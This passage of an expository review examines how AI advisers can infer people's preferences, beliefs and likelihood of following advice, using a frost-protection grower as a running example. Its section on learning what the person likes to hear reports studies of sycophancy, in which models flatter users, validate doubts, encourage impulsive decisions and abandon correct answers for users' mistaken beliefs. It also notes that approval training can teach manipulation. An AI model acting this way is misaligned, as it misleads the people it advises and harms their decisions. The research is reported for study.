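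2. Choose any reward function at all. Some planner turns it into π, if only the planner that produces π whatever the person wants. Behaviour therefore rules out no set of wants.
3. Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Since anyone can compute π from a pair that fits, no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
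4. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. The grower might want nothing and merely act out π. He might want to do exactly what he does each night, and never make a mistake. He might want the opposite of everything he does, and always choose what he wants least. Each description needs only π and a few extra lines of program.
5. A believable pair needs more. It has to record how large each of his errors is in each situation, and people from different cultures, or even the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as an error.

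A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs. It doesn't even rule out the exact opposite of what the person wants, because reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner gives the same behaviour and makes the program barely longer. For example, a grower who keeps saving his crop from frost could be described as wanting it to freeze but reasoning so badly that he always protects it.

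Steps 1 and 2 are beyond dispute. Steps 3 and 4 hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann offer step 5 as a conjecture, supported by evidence about human judgement. They conclude that an observer must bring in "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which it could not have learned from behaviour alone. People judge each other's wants every day and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

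### Replies to the argument

One reply is to use what psychologists know about human error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that estimated people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. If the adviser knows that this grower halves risks, it can infer what he wants. But it will mistake any error it doesn't account for for a preference. The common assumption that people err at random has this weakness, because it treats a mistake that someone makes every night as a preference.

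More data can also help, once the adviser has an assumption for interpreting it. If it assumes that growers who misread percentages understand counts, it can announce "frost on 3 nights out of 10 like this one" and see whether the grower turns on the sprinklers. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice to work out what a person wants.

The easiest reply is to ask him, "What do you think the chance of frost is tonight?" The man who halves risks will say 15%, and the man who tolerates them will say 30%. His answer is also behaviour, so the adviser still has to assume he understood the question and replied honestly. That is a mild assumption for a question about frost, but a stronger one for questions about his values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers change with the order of the questions and that people overlook their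 own biases.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) shows how much an observer can infer when it knows what kind of error to expect. The paper's simulated user must look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it, and walk to the matching exit. At each step, the user loses each memory of the object with probability θ, then does the best it can with what remains. A user with perfect memory takes the shortest route. One with θ = 0.7 forgets and goes back to check, and one with θ = 1 guesses without looking.

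The observer starts with many candidate values of θ. It simulates what a user with each value would remember, and gives more weight to the values that best predict the user's actual moves. By step 45 its average error had fallen by 90%, although in one run it took longer to tell a θ of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because users with similar memories make similar moves. An assistant that used these estimates mostly left users alone if they had good memories, reminded forgetful users of what they had seen, and gave more direct instructions to those with almost no memory.

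The observer knew the maze, the user's goal and the form of the memory error in advance, and had to find only one number. The users were simulations that followed the observer's model exactly. So Zhu and colleagues avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming most of the answer. That is reasonable when the goal is obvious, as when someone is looking for a lost phone, but a grower's attitude to risk is not obvious and is what the adviser needs to find out.

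### Learning what the person likes to hear

A worried grower may prefer "you'll probably be fine" to "run the sprinklers". A system that learns from his ratings will give him more reassurance, even on nights when he loses his crop as a result. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the system assumes that he makes no errors when he rates advice, so it treats what comforts him as what is good for him. The result is sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as agreement where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with a grower who is right is not sycophantic.

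OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for which the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it in advance liked it. The company began to withdraw it three days later. It believes that the ratings and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Training on approval can also teach a system to manipulate people, which is a more serious failure.

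Ratings are probably only part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human judgements and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

Information about the user has a clearer effect. The same researchers sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in every model, by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the particular user. The small increase for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model can be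 given a user's profile and still disagree with them.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations that 38 students had held with a chatbot over two weeks. They asked five models for advice about personal conflicts in which an online forum had judged the asker to be in the wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no information about the user, 30% of its replies did not suggest any fault on the user's part. A profile distilled from the student's chats raised that rate by about 45 percentage points, while the chats themselves raised it by 12. The profile added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

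A summary can do more harm than the conversation it came from. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) traced much of the problem to the way memory software takes notes. The notes tended to keep the user's opinion and lose the assistant's correction. They generated conversations in which a user voiced a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation, and up to 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. If the user had accepted the correction during the chat, the rate on moral questions with one memory product fell from 42% to 7%.

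Notes about a user who was right had the opposite effect, correcting most of the models' wrong moral answers. The models treated the user's opinions, true or false, as evidence about the world. *PersistBench* (2026) describes similar failures with other kinds of memory, in which models flatter the user's stored self-image or defer to the user's claimed expertise.

A memory system for growers should therefore keep wants separate from opinions. The recommendation should take into account the grower's costs and his tolerance for risk. His belief that the hollow shelters his trees should not influence the forecast, and the adviser needs to know about it only to correct him.

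## Explaining the gap between what the person believes and what is true

The grower who believes that a hollow shelters his trees needs correcting, but he is probably wrong about other things too. If an adviser lists all his mistakes, the grower may overlook the one that matters tonight. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed a method for choosing which mistakes to correct. A system using the method has its own model of the task and an estimate of the person's model, and it searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan look best to the person. They designed the method for robots that explain their plans, but an adviser can use it to explain a recommendation.

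### Choosing which mistakes to correct

Suppose an adviser recommends that a grower run the sprinklers tonight. They agree that a frost on an unprotected crop would cost 10,000, but they differ on four other points.

| | Adviser's model | Grower's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of frost in the hollow | 30% | 5% |
| Smoky fires, at 1,000 a night | Do not protect the crop | Protect the crop |
| Cost of running the sprinklers | 2,000 | 1,800 |
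| When a frost would begin | 3 a.m. | 5 a.m. |

The next table gives the average cost of each choice as the grower would see it after various corrections.

| Corrected | Do nothing | Light fires | Run sprinklers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Chance of frost | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Fires | 500 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Chance of frost and fires | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 |

Correcting just one of the person's four mistaken beliefs doesn't make the sprinklers look best to them. Of the six possible pairs of corrections, only correcting the beliefs about the chance of frost and the fires does, so the adviser explains those two points and leaves out the price and the hour.

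If the adviser corrected only the grower's estimate of the chance of frost, the correction would be true but would leave him worse off. He would light his fires, which would actually cost him 4,000 on average, when doing nothing would have cost 3,000. An adviser that does not know about his faith in fires cannot foresee this. If many growers share the belief, though, a leaflet warning them all about it would work just as well.

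In the general method, a model lists the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. R is the system's model, H is the system's estimate of the person's model, and π is the plan the system recommends, which has the lowest total cost in R. The search goes as follows.

1. Find the cheapest plan in H. If π costs no more than that plan, the person already has reason to accept it.
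2. Otherwise, list the facts on which H and R differ. Make several copies of H and change one of these facts in each copy to match R.
3. Find the cheapest plan in each copy. Stop at the first copy in which no plan is cheaper than π.
4. If there is no such copy, try sets of two changes, then three, and so on. The changes in the successful copy are the explanation.

Every change must agree with R, so the system can assert only what its own model contains. Without that rule, the same search could produce persuasive falsehoods.

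Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot called Fetch, which may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this sees the robot tuck its arm before carrying a block across the room and thinks the step wastes time. Telling the person only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the plan.

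But that explanation can fail later. If the person learns that the robot must also lower its torso, but not that tucking the arm does this, they will expect an extra step and again think the plan is wrong. The researchers therefore also describe a longer explanation that nothing else in the robot's model can overturn. It consists of two facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. An adviser who will speak to the grower again next week has reason to prefer this kind of explanation.

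Even the shortest explanation can be long. Chakraborti and colleagues deleted facts at random from the person's model in three standard planning problems. In two of them, one to three corrections out of about ten were enough, but in the third, a delivery problem, the person needed four or five out of five. Finding the shortest explanation also takes much longer as the number of differences grows. In block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

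The method lets a robot correct a person who is mistaken about its goal, which makes sense because the person is trying to understand the robot's plan. This suits advice less well, because the grower's goals are his own. If he would rather sleep than save 1,000, the adviser should accept that preference and use it when working out the best plan, and reconcile only his beliefs about the world.

### Where the estimate of the person comes from

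In a follow-up, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tried the method on people. The 27 participants each played the commander of a robot searching a building after a disaster, but their map of the building was out of date. They had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one, and could give up a few points for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map. Most participants who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. The study did not compare them with people who could get no explanation, and the researchers knew exactly what each participant believed because they had drawn the map.

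Another 22 participants played the robot's role and marked corrections on a colleague's map. Most of those who had no limit on how much they could mark marked every difference. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most people marked only the smallest set of differences that justified the route. People can evidently make this kind of selection themselves when they can see both maps.

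The robot could also avoid explaining by taking the route the commander expected. These routes had an average plan cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for its own best routes. Similarly, an adviser that recommends what the grower already intended to do doesn't have to convince him, but the grower may lose his crop.

Outside an experiment, the adviser isn't given a description of what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that people would find it cumbersome to describe all their beliefs. It proposes that a language model use the person's question and the robot's own records to predict the relevant differences between the person's beliefs and the robot's. A question can reveal what someone believes. For example, a grower who asks how many fires to light tonight has shown that he thinks fires work. If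 he is wrong, his question is what *BASIS* (2026) calls a belief-reality mismatch, a request that rests on incomplete, outdated or incorrect assumptions.

The adviser can also rely on the person's questions. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), people challenge a plan by asking why it does not do something else, and the system treats the question as a constraint on a new plan. If the grower asks "Why not light fires?", the adviser can work out that fires would cost 4,000 on average and sprinklers 2,000. The analysis is still impersonal, but it helps only if the grower thinks to ask, and a grower who is sure his hollow is warm may never ask about it.

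An adviser who knows everything a person believes may still not know what to tell them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that there can be more than one smallest set of corrections, and that people value some of these sets more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

### An experiment with predicted mistakes

An adviser that does not know what a person believes can guess from what people usually get wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this with 628 adults in the United States in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025). Participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose which of seven exercises would be best for each. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes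 exercising indoors in a group.

Each participant first made five choices alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The researchers measured learning by accuracy on the last five, adjusted for accuracy on the first five. The conditions were:

- no AI;
- an AI suggestion with an ordinary explanation, which lists everything in its favour;
- a suggestion that the AI contrasts with the answer a person would probably give;
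- a suggestion that the AI contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise;
- a suggestion that comes after the participant has answered, and that the AI contrasts with that answer.

The AI suggested pilates for Natalie. The ordinary explanation covered intensity, goals and preferences. The other explanation compared pilates with resistance training, which it predicted many people would choose, and covered only the greater benefit of pilates for flexibility. A simple statistical model identified where the two exercises differed, and GPT-4 put the result into prose.

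| Condition | Later unaided accuracy | Compared with no AI | Compared with ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with predicted answer | 0.47 | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Contrast with own answer | 0.43 | Significantly better | No significant difference |
| Contrast with random exercise | 0.41 | Significantly better | Not reported |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 | No significant difference | – |
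| No AI | 0.32 | – | No significant difference |

The 0.47 for predicted answers was not significantly higher than the 0.43 for people's own answers or the 0.41 for random ones, although the difference from random answers came closer to significance (p = 0.09, where the usual limit is 0.05).

Buçinca and colleagues fitted a population-level model of human choices to 100 answers from 20 other people. It made the same prediction for every participant, so the experiment does not prove that an adviser should model the individual. The model was also rough. Given two exercises, it correctly predicted which one a person would prefer 69% of the time. The researchers expect models of individuals to teach people more, because the 20 people's answers varied widely, but they did not test this.

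Even the value of the population-level model is uncertain. A random exercise was often reasonable for the fictional person, so part of the benefit may have come simply from comparing two options. A random alternative would probably be less useful in medicine, where most treatments are irrelevant to a given patient.

An AI that asks people for their answer first doesn't need to predict it. Asking first was not significantly worse than predicting, but the data also fit a moderate advantage for prediction. People who answered first also saw fewer contrasts, because those who agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation. They reported feeling less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw a predicted answer. An adviser that asks first may therefore teach nearly as well without a user model, but people may like it less.

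The type of explanation made little difference while the AI was helping. Participants chose correctly 58% of the time with ordinary explanations, 56% with predicted answers and 57% when they answered first, compared with 31% without AI. The researchers deliberately made four of the AI's 14 suggestions wrong, and people followed those between 54% and 59% of the time whatever explanation they saw. The user model improved what people learned but not the decisions they made with the AI's help. For a grower, it would help mainly on later nights, when he had to judge the hollow for himself.

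### Can AI systems work out what people believe?

Language models could form the estimate of the person from a conversation, if they can keep track of who knows what. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, tested six models on this in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-6.1 Sol. They tested separately whether a model could infer beliefs and whether it could act on them. All the people in the tests were simulated.

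In the calendar test, five colleagues share their calendars. Two of them then learn that an appointment they thought they could move is fixed, and tell either the whole group or a single go-between. The model reads the whole story, and has to state what each colleague believes about everyone's calendar and draw up the schedule of five meetings that would look best to each of them. For a colleague who missed the news, the correct answer is the schedule that looks best on the old calendars, even if it would not work.

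In the stories that allowed a comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 sets of beliefs right but only 309 of the 455 schedules (68%). On a smaller set of stories, giving it the correct beliefs in symbolic form raised its score from 69% to 84%, so it still made mistakes when it didn't have to infer the beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got every schedule right, with or without this help.

Most of Claude's failures were probably scheduling errors. Yin et al. calculated that a perfect scheduler that used everyone's real calendar and ignored what each colleague knew would have been right in 466 of 485 cases. In the other 19, where beliefs changed the answer, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each got 10 right and Gemini got all 19.

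The household test asked where people in a house believe that various objects are, given what they have seen and heard.

| Model | Beliefs correct from the story | Beliefs correct when told what each person had learned | Household tasks completed, of 40 | Tasks completed when given the correct beliefs, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99% | 100% | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 100% | 38 | 40 |
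| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 92% | 38 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 91% | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 69% | 2 | 1 |

Claude was weakest at recognizing when a person did not know where something was, which it reported correctly only 48% of the time. It still completed almost all the tasks, perhaps because a task may depend on only one or two of the beliefs. By contrast, when the small Qwen3.5-9B was given a correct account of a person's beliefs, it could nearly always name where that person would look for an object, but in most of the tasks it never gave anyone an instruction.

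The best models can therefore infer beliefs from a full record of who saw what, but advisers seldom have such a record. The grower trusts his hollow because he has a mistaken theory about cold air, not because he missed a message. The tests of Yin and colleagues don't include mistaken theories of that kind.

### Anticipating the reply

An adviser can also use a model of the user to check its draft. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, also from October 2026, Zeng, Das and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write an answer, predict the user's reply, and revise the answer if the predicted reply was a complaint. The user sees only the final version. During training, a larger model simulated the user and reacted to every draft, including the discarded ones, so that the smaller model could compare its predictions with those reactions.

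The fairest comparison is with an assistant that followed the same steps and had the same rewards, but no training in prediction.

| Task | Without prediction training | With prediction training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Program tests passed | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Similarity of document to the one the user wanted (0–100) | 18.0 | 19.1 |

The gains are small relative to the statistical uncertainty, especially in mathematics, but they are all in the same direction. The trained assistant also needed 8% fewer replies from the user in programming and 17% fewer in writing.

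An assistant cannot use prediction to learn a fact that only the user knows. Zeng and colleagues observe that an assistant that guesses such a fact and revises its draft to match becomes overconfident, and that it should ask instead. Their assistant learned to ask questions in about a third of its turns on writing tasks, where the request left most of the document unspecified, but never in mathematics, where the problem was fully stated. When the researchers pushed it to ask more often, its scores fell on all three kinds of task they tested.

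The same simulator played the user in training and testing, so the assistant may have learned the habits of one artificial user. The researchers call a study with real people the most important next step. According to Zeng and colleagues, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that gains on fixed tests of theory of mind may not carry over to live interaction.

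### When the person misjudges what the adviser knows

A grower may not mention that his orchard lies in a hollow because he assumes the adviser already knows. To catch this, the adviser needs second-order theory of mind, a model of what the person thinks the adviser believes. In May 2026, *What Do You Think I Think?* by Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni tested such a model with 30 people, who each taught a computer agent a rule for sorting cards, such as putting red cards in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either.

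Teachers tend to keep showing examples that fit the rule and forget to rule out the alternatives. The agent was a hand-built probabilistic program, not a language model. It compared the teacher's choices with what people would do under two known biases, and estimated what the teacher thought the agent had learned. When this differed from what it had actually learned, it told the teacher. For example, it would say that the teacher seemed to want it to know that the rule concerned shape, but that the rule could still concern the cards' fill.

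Each participant also taught two agents that reported only their own uncertainty. One sometimes made two statements at random moments, and the other made two whenever the second-order model would have spoken. After two statements, participants chose significantly more informative cards for the second-order agent than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback more useful (3.62, versus 3.14 for each of the others).

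Most other measures showed no significant difference, including lesson length and the teachers' confidence that the agent had understood. Many participants said they could not tell the agents apart or found them equally easy to teach. The task was simple, and the designers had chosen in advance which two biases to look for.

Still, this experiment used real people and a model that adapted to each of them, so it is closer to personal advice than the tests on simulated users. It does not show whether the adaptation was necessary. Every agent could mention only one feature of the rule in each statement, so Callaghan and colleagues did not compare the second-order agent with one that displayed everything it knew and did not know. An adviser could do that by adding the same line to every grower's forecast: "This figure is for the weather station and does not account for hollows."

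## Allowing for whether the person will follow the advice

A grower can understand a recommendation, agree with it and still not carry it out. Adherence is the probability that a decision-maker carries out a recommendation. An adviser who assumes full adherence can do harm even when recommending the best plan available.

Suppose the chance of frost is 30%, and any frost will begin after 3 a.m. The grower usually starts his sprinklers at dusk, which costs 2,000. Starting them at 2 a.m. would protect the crop just as well and cost only 1,500, so the best plan is to wait until then. But suppose that at each step there is only a 50% chance that he follows the adviser's recommendation, and that otherwise he does what he usually does, which at 2 a.m. is sleep.

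| What happens | Probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| He starts the sprinklers at dusk | 50% | 2,000 |
| He waits, then gets up and starts them | 25% | 1,500 |
| He waits, then sleeps through | 25% | 3,000 |

His average cost is 2,125, more than he would have paid with no advice. Waiting makes sense only for someone who will get up. His own habits are safe if he starts at dusk, but they leave the orchard unprotected if he waits. With these costs, the adviser should recommend waiting only if the chance that he will follow through is more than two-thirds.

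### A model of partial adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, set out a general model of this problem. The person has a usual policy, π_base, and the adviser recommends another, π_alg. In each state the person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does as usual. The effective policy, which describes what the person actually does, is therefore

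π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

Their main example has five states. The person starts in state 1, makes two moves, and then stays forever in either state 4, which is good, or state 5, which is a dead end.

| State | Reward per step | Usual move | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | To 3 | To 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | To 5 | To 4 |
| 3 | 0 | To 4 | To 5 |
| 4 | 1 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 0 | Stay | Stay |

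With a discount factor of 0.5, each reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. Reaching state 4 on the second move is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + ..., which adds up to 0.5. The usual policy gets there through state 3 and returns 0.5, while the recommended policy goes through state 2, earns an extra 0.05 on the way, and returns 0.55.

Someone who follows the advice only some of the time can end up in the dead end, because both their usual move from state 2 and the recommended move from state 3 lead there. The average return is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95), where θ is the adherence rate, so the advice helps only if adherence is above 95%.

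The recommended move from state 3 is a blunder, but it does no harm to a person who always follows the advice, because they never enter that state. Recommending a move from 3 to 4 instead reduces the harm to a person who follows only some of the advice, but does not eliminate it.

| Adherence | Return with the original advice | Return with the corrected advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
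| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.419 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.350 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that the harm has no upper limit. For any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount M, there is a decision problem in which people who partly follow the best policy do worse by at least M than people who get no advice. In the example, the harm grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, because a lasting stay in the dead end outweighs the single reward of 0.1 by more and more. The proof doesn't establish how common such problems are.

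### Planning for partial adherence

The adviser can correct for this by choosing the recommendation that leads to the best effective policy. To find it, the adviser replaces each action with a mixture, in which the person takes that action with probability θ and their usual one otherwise. The adviser then solves the altered problem by standard methods. In the five-state example, the adviser should recommend the corrected route when adherence is above 90% and the usual policy when it is lower. Advice chosen this way never leaves the person worse off on average than no advice, since the adviser can always recommend what the person already does.

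The adviser doesn't need to know θ exactly. If it knows only a range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guarantee. But it can learn about adherence only when its recommendation differs from the person's habit. If a grower always starts at dusk, an adviser who tells him to start at dusk can't learn whether he listens.

Partial adherence doesn't change the best advice when each decision stands alone and the person is equally likely to follow any recommendation. If tonight's choice has no effect on later ones, a grower who ignores "run the sprinklers" is no worse off than if he had heard nothing. But the best advice can change if he is more likely to follow some recommendations than others. Suppose protecting the whole orchard would save him 1,000 on average but he would follow that advice only three times in ten, while protecting half would save 500 and he would follow that advice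 nine times in ten. Recommending the whole orchard then saves 300 on average, and recommending half saves 450.

The loss from assuming that people always follow advice depends heavily on what they do when they ignore it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a patient whose treatment could be a low, medium or high dose of a drug. If the usual policy was always to give the low dose, an adviser who assumed full adherence lost up to 6.5% of the best achievable return. The loss was at most 1% if the usual dose was medium, and almost nothing if it was high. In a simulated maintenance problem where the owner's usual policy was never to repair the machine, the loss reached 13%. An adviser therefore needs to know what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

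### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Businesses are a good place to study adherence because they record how often staff override software. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car parts retailer. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode the software's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. But the merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants' knowledge is more useful when the software has little sales history to learn from.

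*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers' selective overrides improved the forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when the managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had badly designed incentives.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, changed the advice itself. Software at the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tells workers which box to use for each order, and workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some used a smaller box because they knew that certain goods fold or compress, which the software did not take into account. Others took a larger box because they found the instructions hard or tiresome to follow exactly.

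The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized trial, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the targeted packages under the new system and 29.5% under the old one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reported in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

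This is good evidence that an adviser can gain by anticipating what people will do, although the gain was modest and the study judged success by the company's goals. The system didn't need a theory of what any worker was thinking, but it did depend on the researchers' distinction between the two kinds of override. Workers who choose a smaller box are correcting the software, so predicting and preventing those choices would have made packing worse.

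### Chess engines for weaker partners

Even excellent advice can be useless to someone who cannot follow it up. A chess player can copy a computer's move and then have no idea how to continue. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that allow for a weaker partner and tested them in two team games.

In the coin-toss game, each side has a strong chess engine and a weak one, and a fair coin decides which of them makes each move. The engines cannot consult each other, so the strong one has to plan for the weak one making half of the moves. In "hand and brain", which people also play, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses the move. The weak engine was Maia, which imitates human players. The main tests used a version trained on games by players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

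The researchers compared three new engines with Leela, a conventional engine of superhuman strength. Tree looks ahead by assuming everybody plays like Maia. Expector chooses the move or piece with the best average result, given what the other players are likely to do next. Attuned is a version of Leela retrained on the team games. The table shows each engine's share of the points against Leela, with a draw counting as half a win.

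| Engine | Coin-toss game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, without partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 4.5–12.5% |

All three beat Leela when both sides had weak partners, though Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Being weak was not an advantage in itself. When Maia replaced the strong engine in the coin-toss game, its team scored only 7.5%.

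Part of the success came from exploiting the weak player on the other side. A version of Expector that only set traps for that player scored 62.5% in the coin-toss game, while one that only helped its own partner scored 57%. Expector used the same predictions of a weak player's moves for both purposes.

Hamade and colleagues also tested how much it helps to model the individual. They took 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate one real person, and paired them with an Expector based only on how players of about that rating usually play. The median score was 53.3%, and the Expector won significantly more than half of the points with 18 of the 23. For two players, the researchers also built an Expector around the individual's own style, which scored 68% and 66.5%, compared with 57% and 53% for the general version. Most of the benefit in these two cases therefore came from modeling the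 individual's habits, but the engine still did not model what the player believed or wanted.

An engine with the wrong model of its partner did worse than Leela, which made no allowance for its partner. When the weak players were a weakened version of Stockfish, an engine with a very different style from Maia's, an Expector designed for Maia scored only 44%. The study used no human partners, so we don't yet know how well these engines would work with people, who may also change their play as they get used to a partner.

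### Learning when to say nothing

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat adherence as fixed while the adviser plans, but it can depend on how often the adviser speaks. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, studied this with 1,096 people recruited online. Each participant estimated the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants first gave their own estimate. In some conditions, they then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs.

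One group saw the algorithm's estimate only when a second program predicted that it would help. Noti and Chen had trained this program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to identify cases in which the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. The program used the description of the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate, and it showed the advice in 37% of cases.

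| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was closer | 0.825 | 72% |

The score is 1 minus the average squared error. The last condition used the defendants' actual outcomes, so it shows what a perfect program could achieve. Selective advice scored significantly higher than constant advice, but the difference was small, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Compared with people who always saw the advice, those who got selective advice rated fewer harmless defendants as high-risk (23% against 38%) but missed more of those who went on to break their terms (51% against 42%).

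Uptake, which is how far a person's choice moves towards the advice, is different from decision quality, which is how good the resulting choice is. People in the random condition, who got advice at random moments, adopted it more than twice as often as people who always got it, but made worse estimates. Within the random group, those who happened to get less advice were more likely to adopt it. An adviser can apparently raise uptake just by giving advice less often, whether or not it chooses its moments well.

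Selective advice also let people use their own judgement more. The algorithm never estimated the risk as zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People who got selective advice put the risk at zero in 11% of cases, about as often as people with no advice, and their zero estimates were more accurate than their other estimates.

Noti and Chen did not let the program that decided when to give advice alter the algorithm's estimate, partly so that the estimate would remain an honest prediction rather than a number chosen for its effect. An adherence-aware recommendation lacks that safeguard. A grower who hears "protect half the orchard" may reasonably think that this is the best plan by the adviser's estimate, unless he is told otherwise.

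### When the reason for ignoring advice matters

All these systems work from records of behaviour or from an estimate the person gives. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave out why people ignore advice, because the adviser often cannot find out. They proved that their recommendation is still the best one even if the person ignores advice at the worst possible moments, as long as adherence never falls below θ. But the proof assumes that the adviser is right about the world, and people sometimes ignore advice because it is wrong.

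Suppose two growers each hear "run the sprinklers" on 100 nights when the forecast chance of frost is 30%, and each leaves them off on 40 nights. The first grower forgets. Frost comes on 12 of his 40 nights, so he saves 80,000 on protection and loses 120,000 in crops. The second leaves them off when he sees clouds moving in, because clouds keep the ground warm. Frost comes on only two of his 40 nights, so he saves 80,000 and loses 20,000. Both have an adherence of 60%, but not following the advice loses the first grower 40,000 and gains the second 60,000, so a louder alarm would help only the first.

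The adviser could tell the men apart without asking about clouds, by recording how often frost comes on the nights when each man ignores its advice. Similarly, a retailer can tell from Kesavan and Kushwaha's results that it should let merchants overrule the software on growing products, even if it never learns what the merchants know. But the adviser has to see what happens after people ignore its advice. In medicine it often can't, because a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn what the biopsy would have shown. The adviser then has to ask the doctor for the reason.

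The reason a person doesn't follow advice also determines what would help. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports that reluctance to change was one reason shop managers in a research project departed from the prices their software recommended. It suggests that the software should explain recommendations that break with an old rule of thumb. An explanation wouldn't help a grower who agrees with the plan but sleeps through his alarm, because he needs a plan that is easier to follow.

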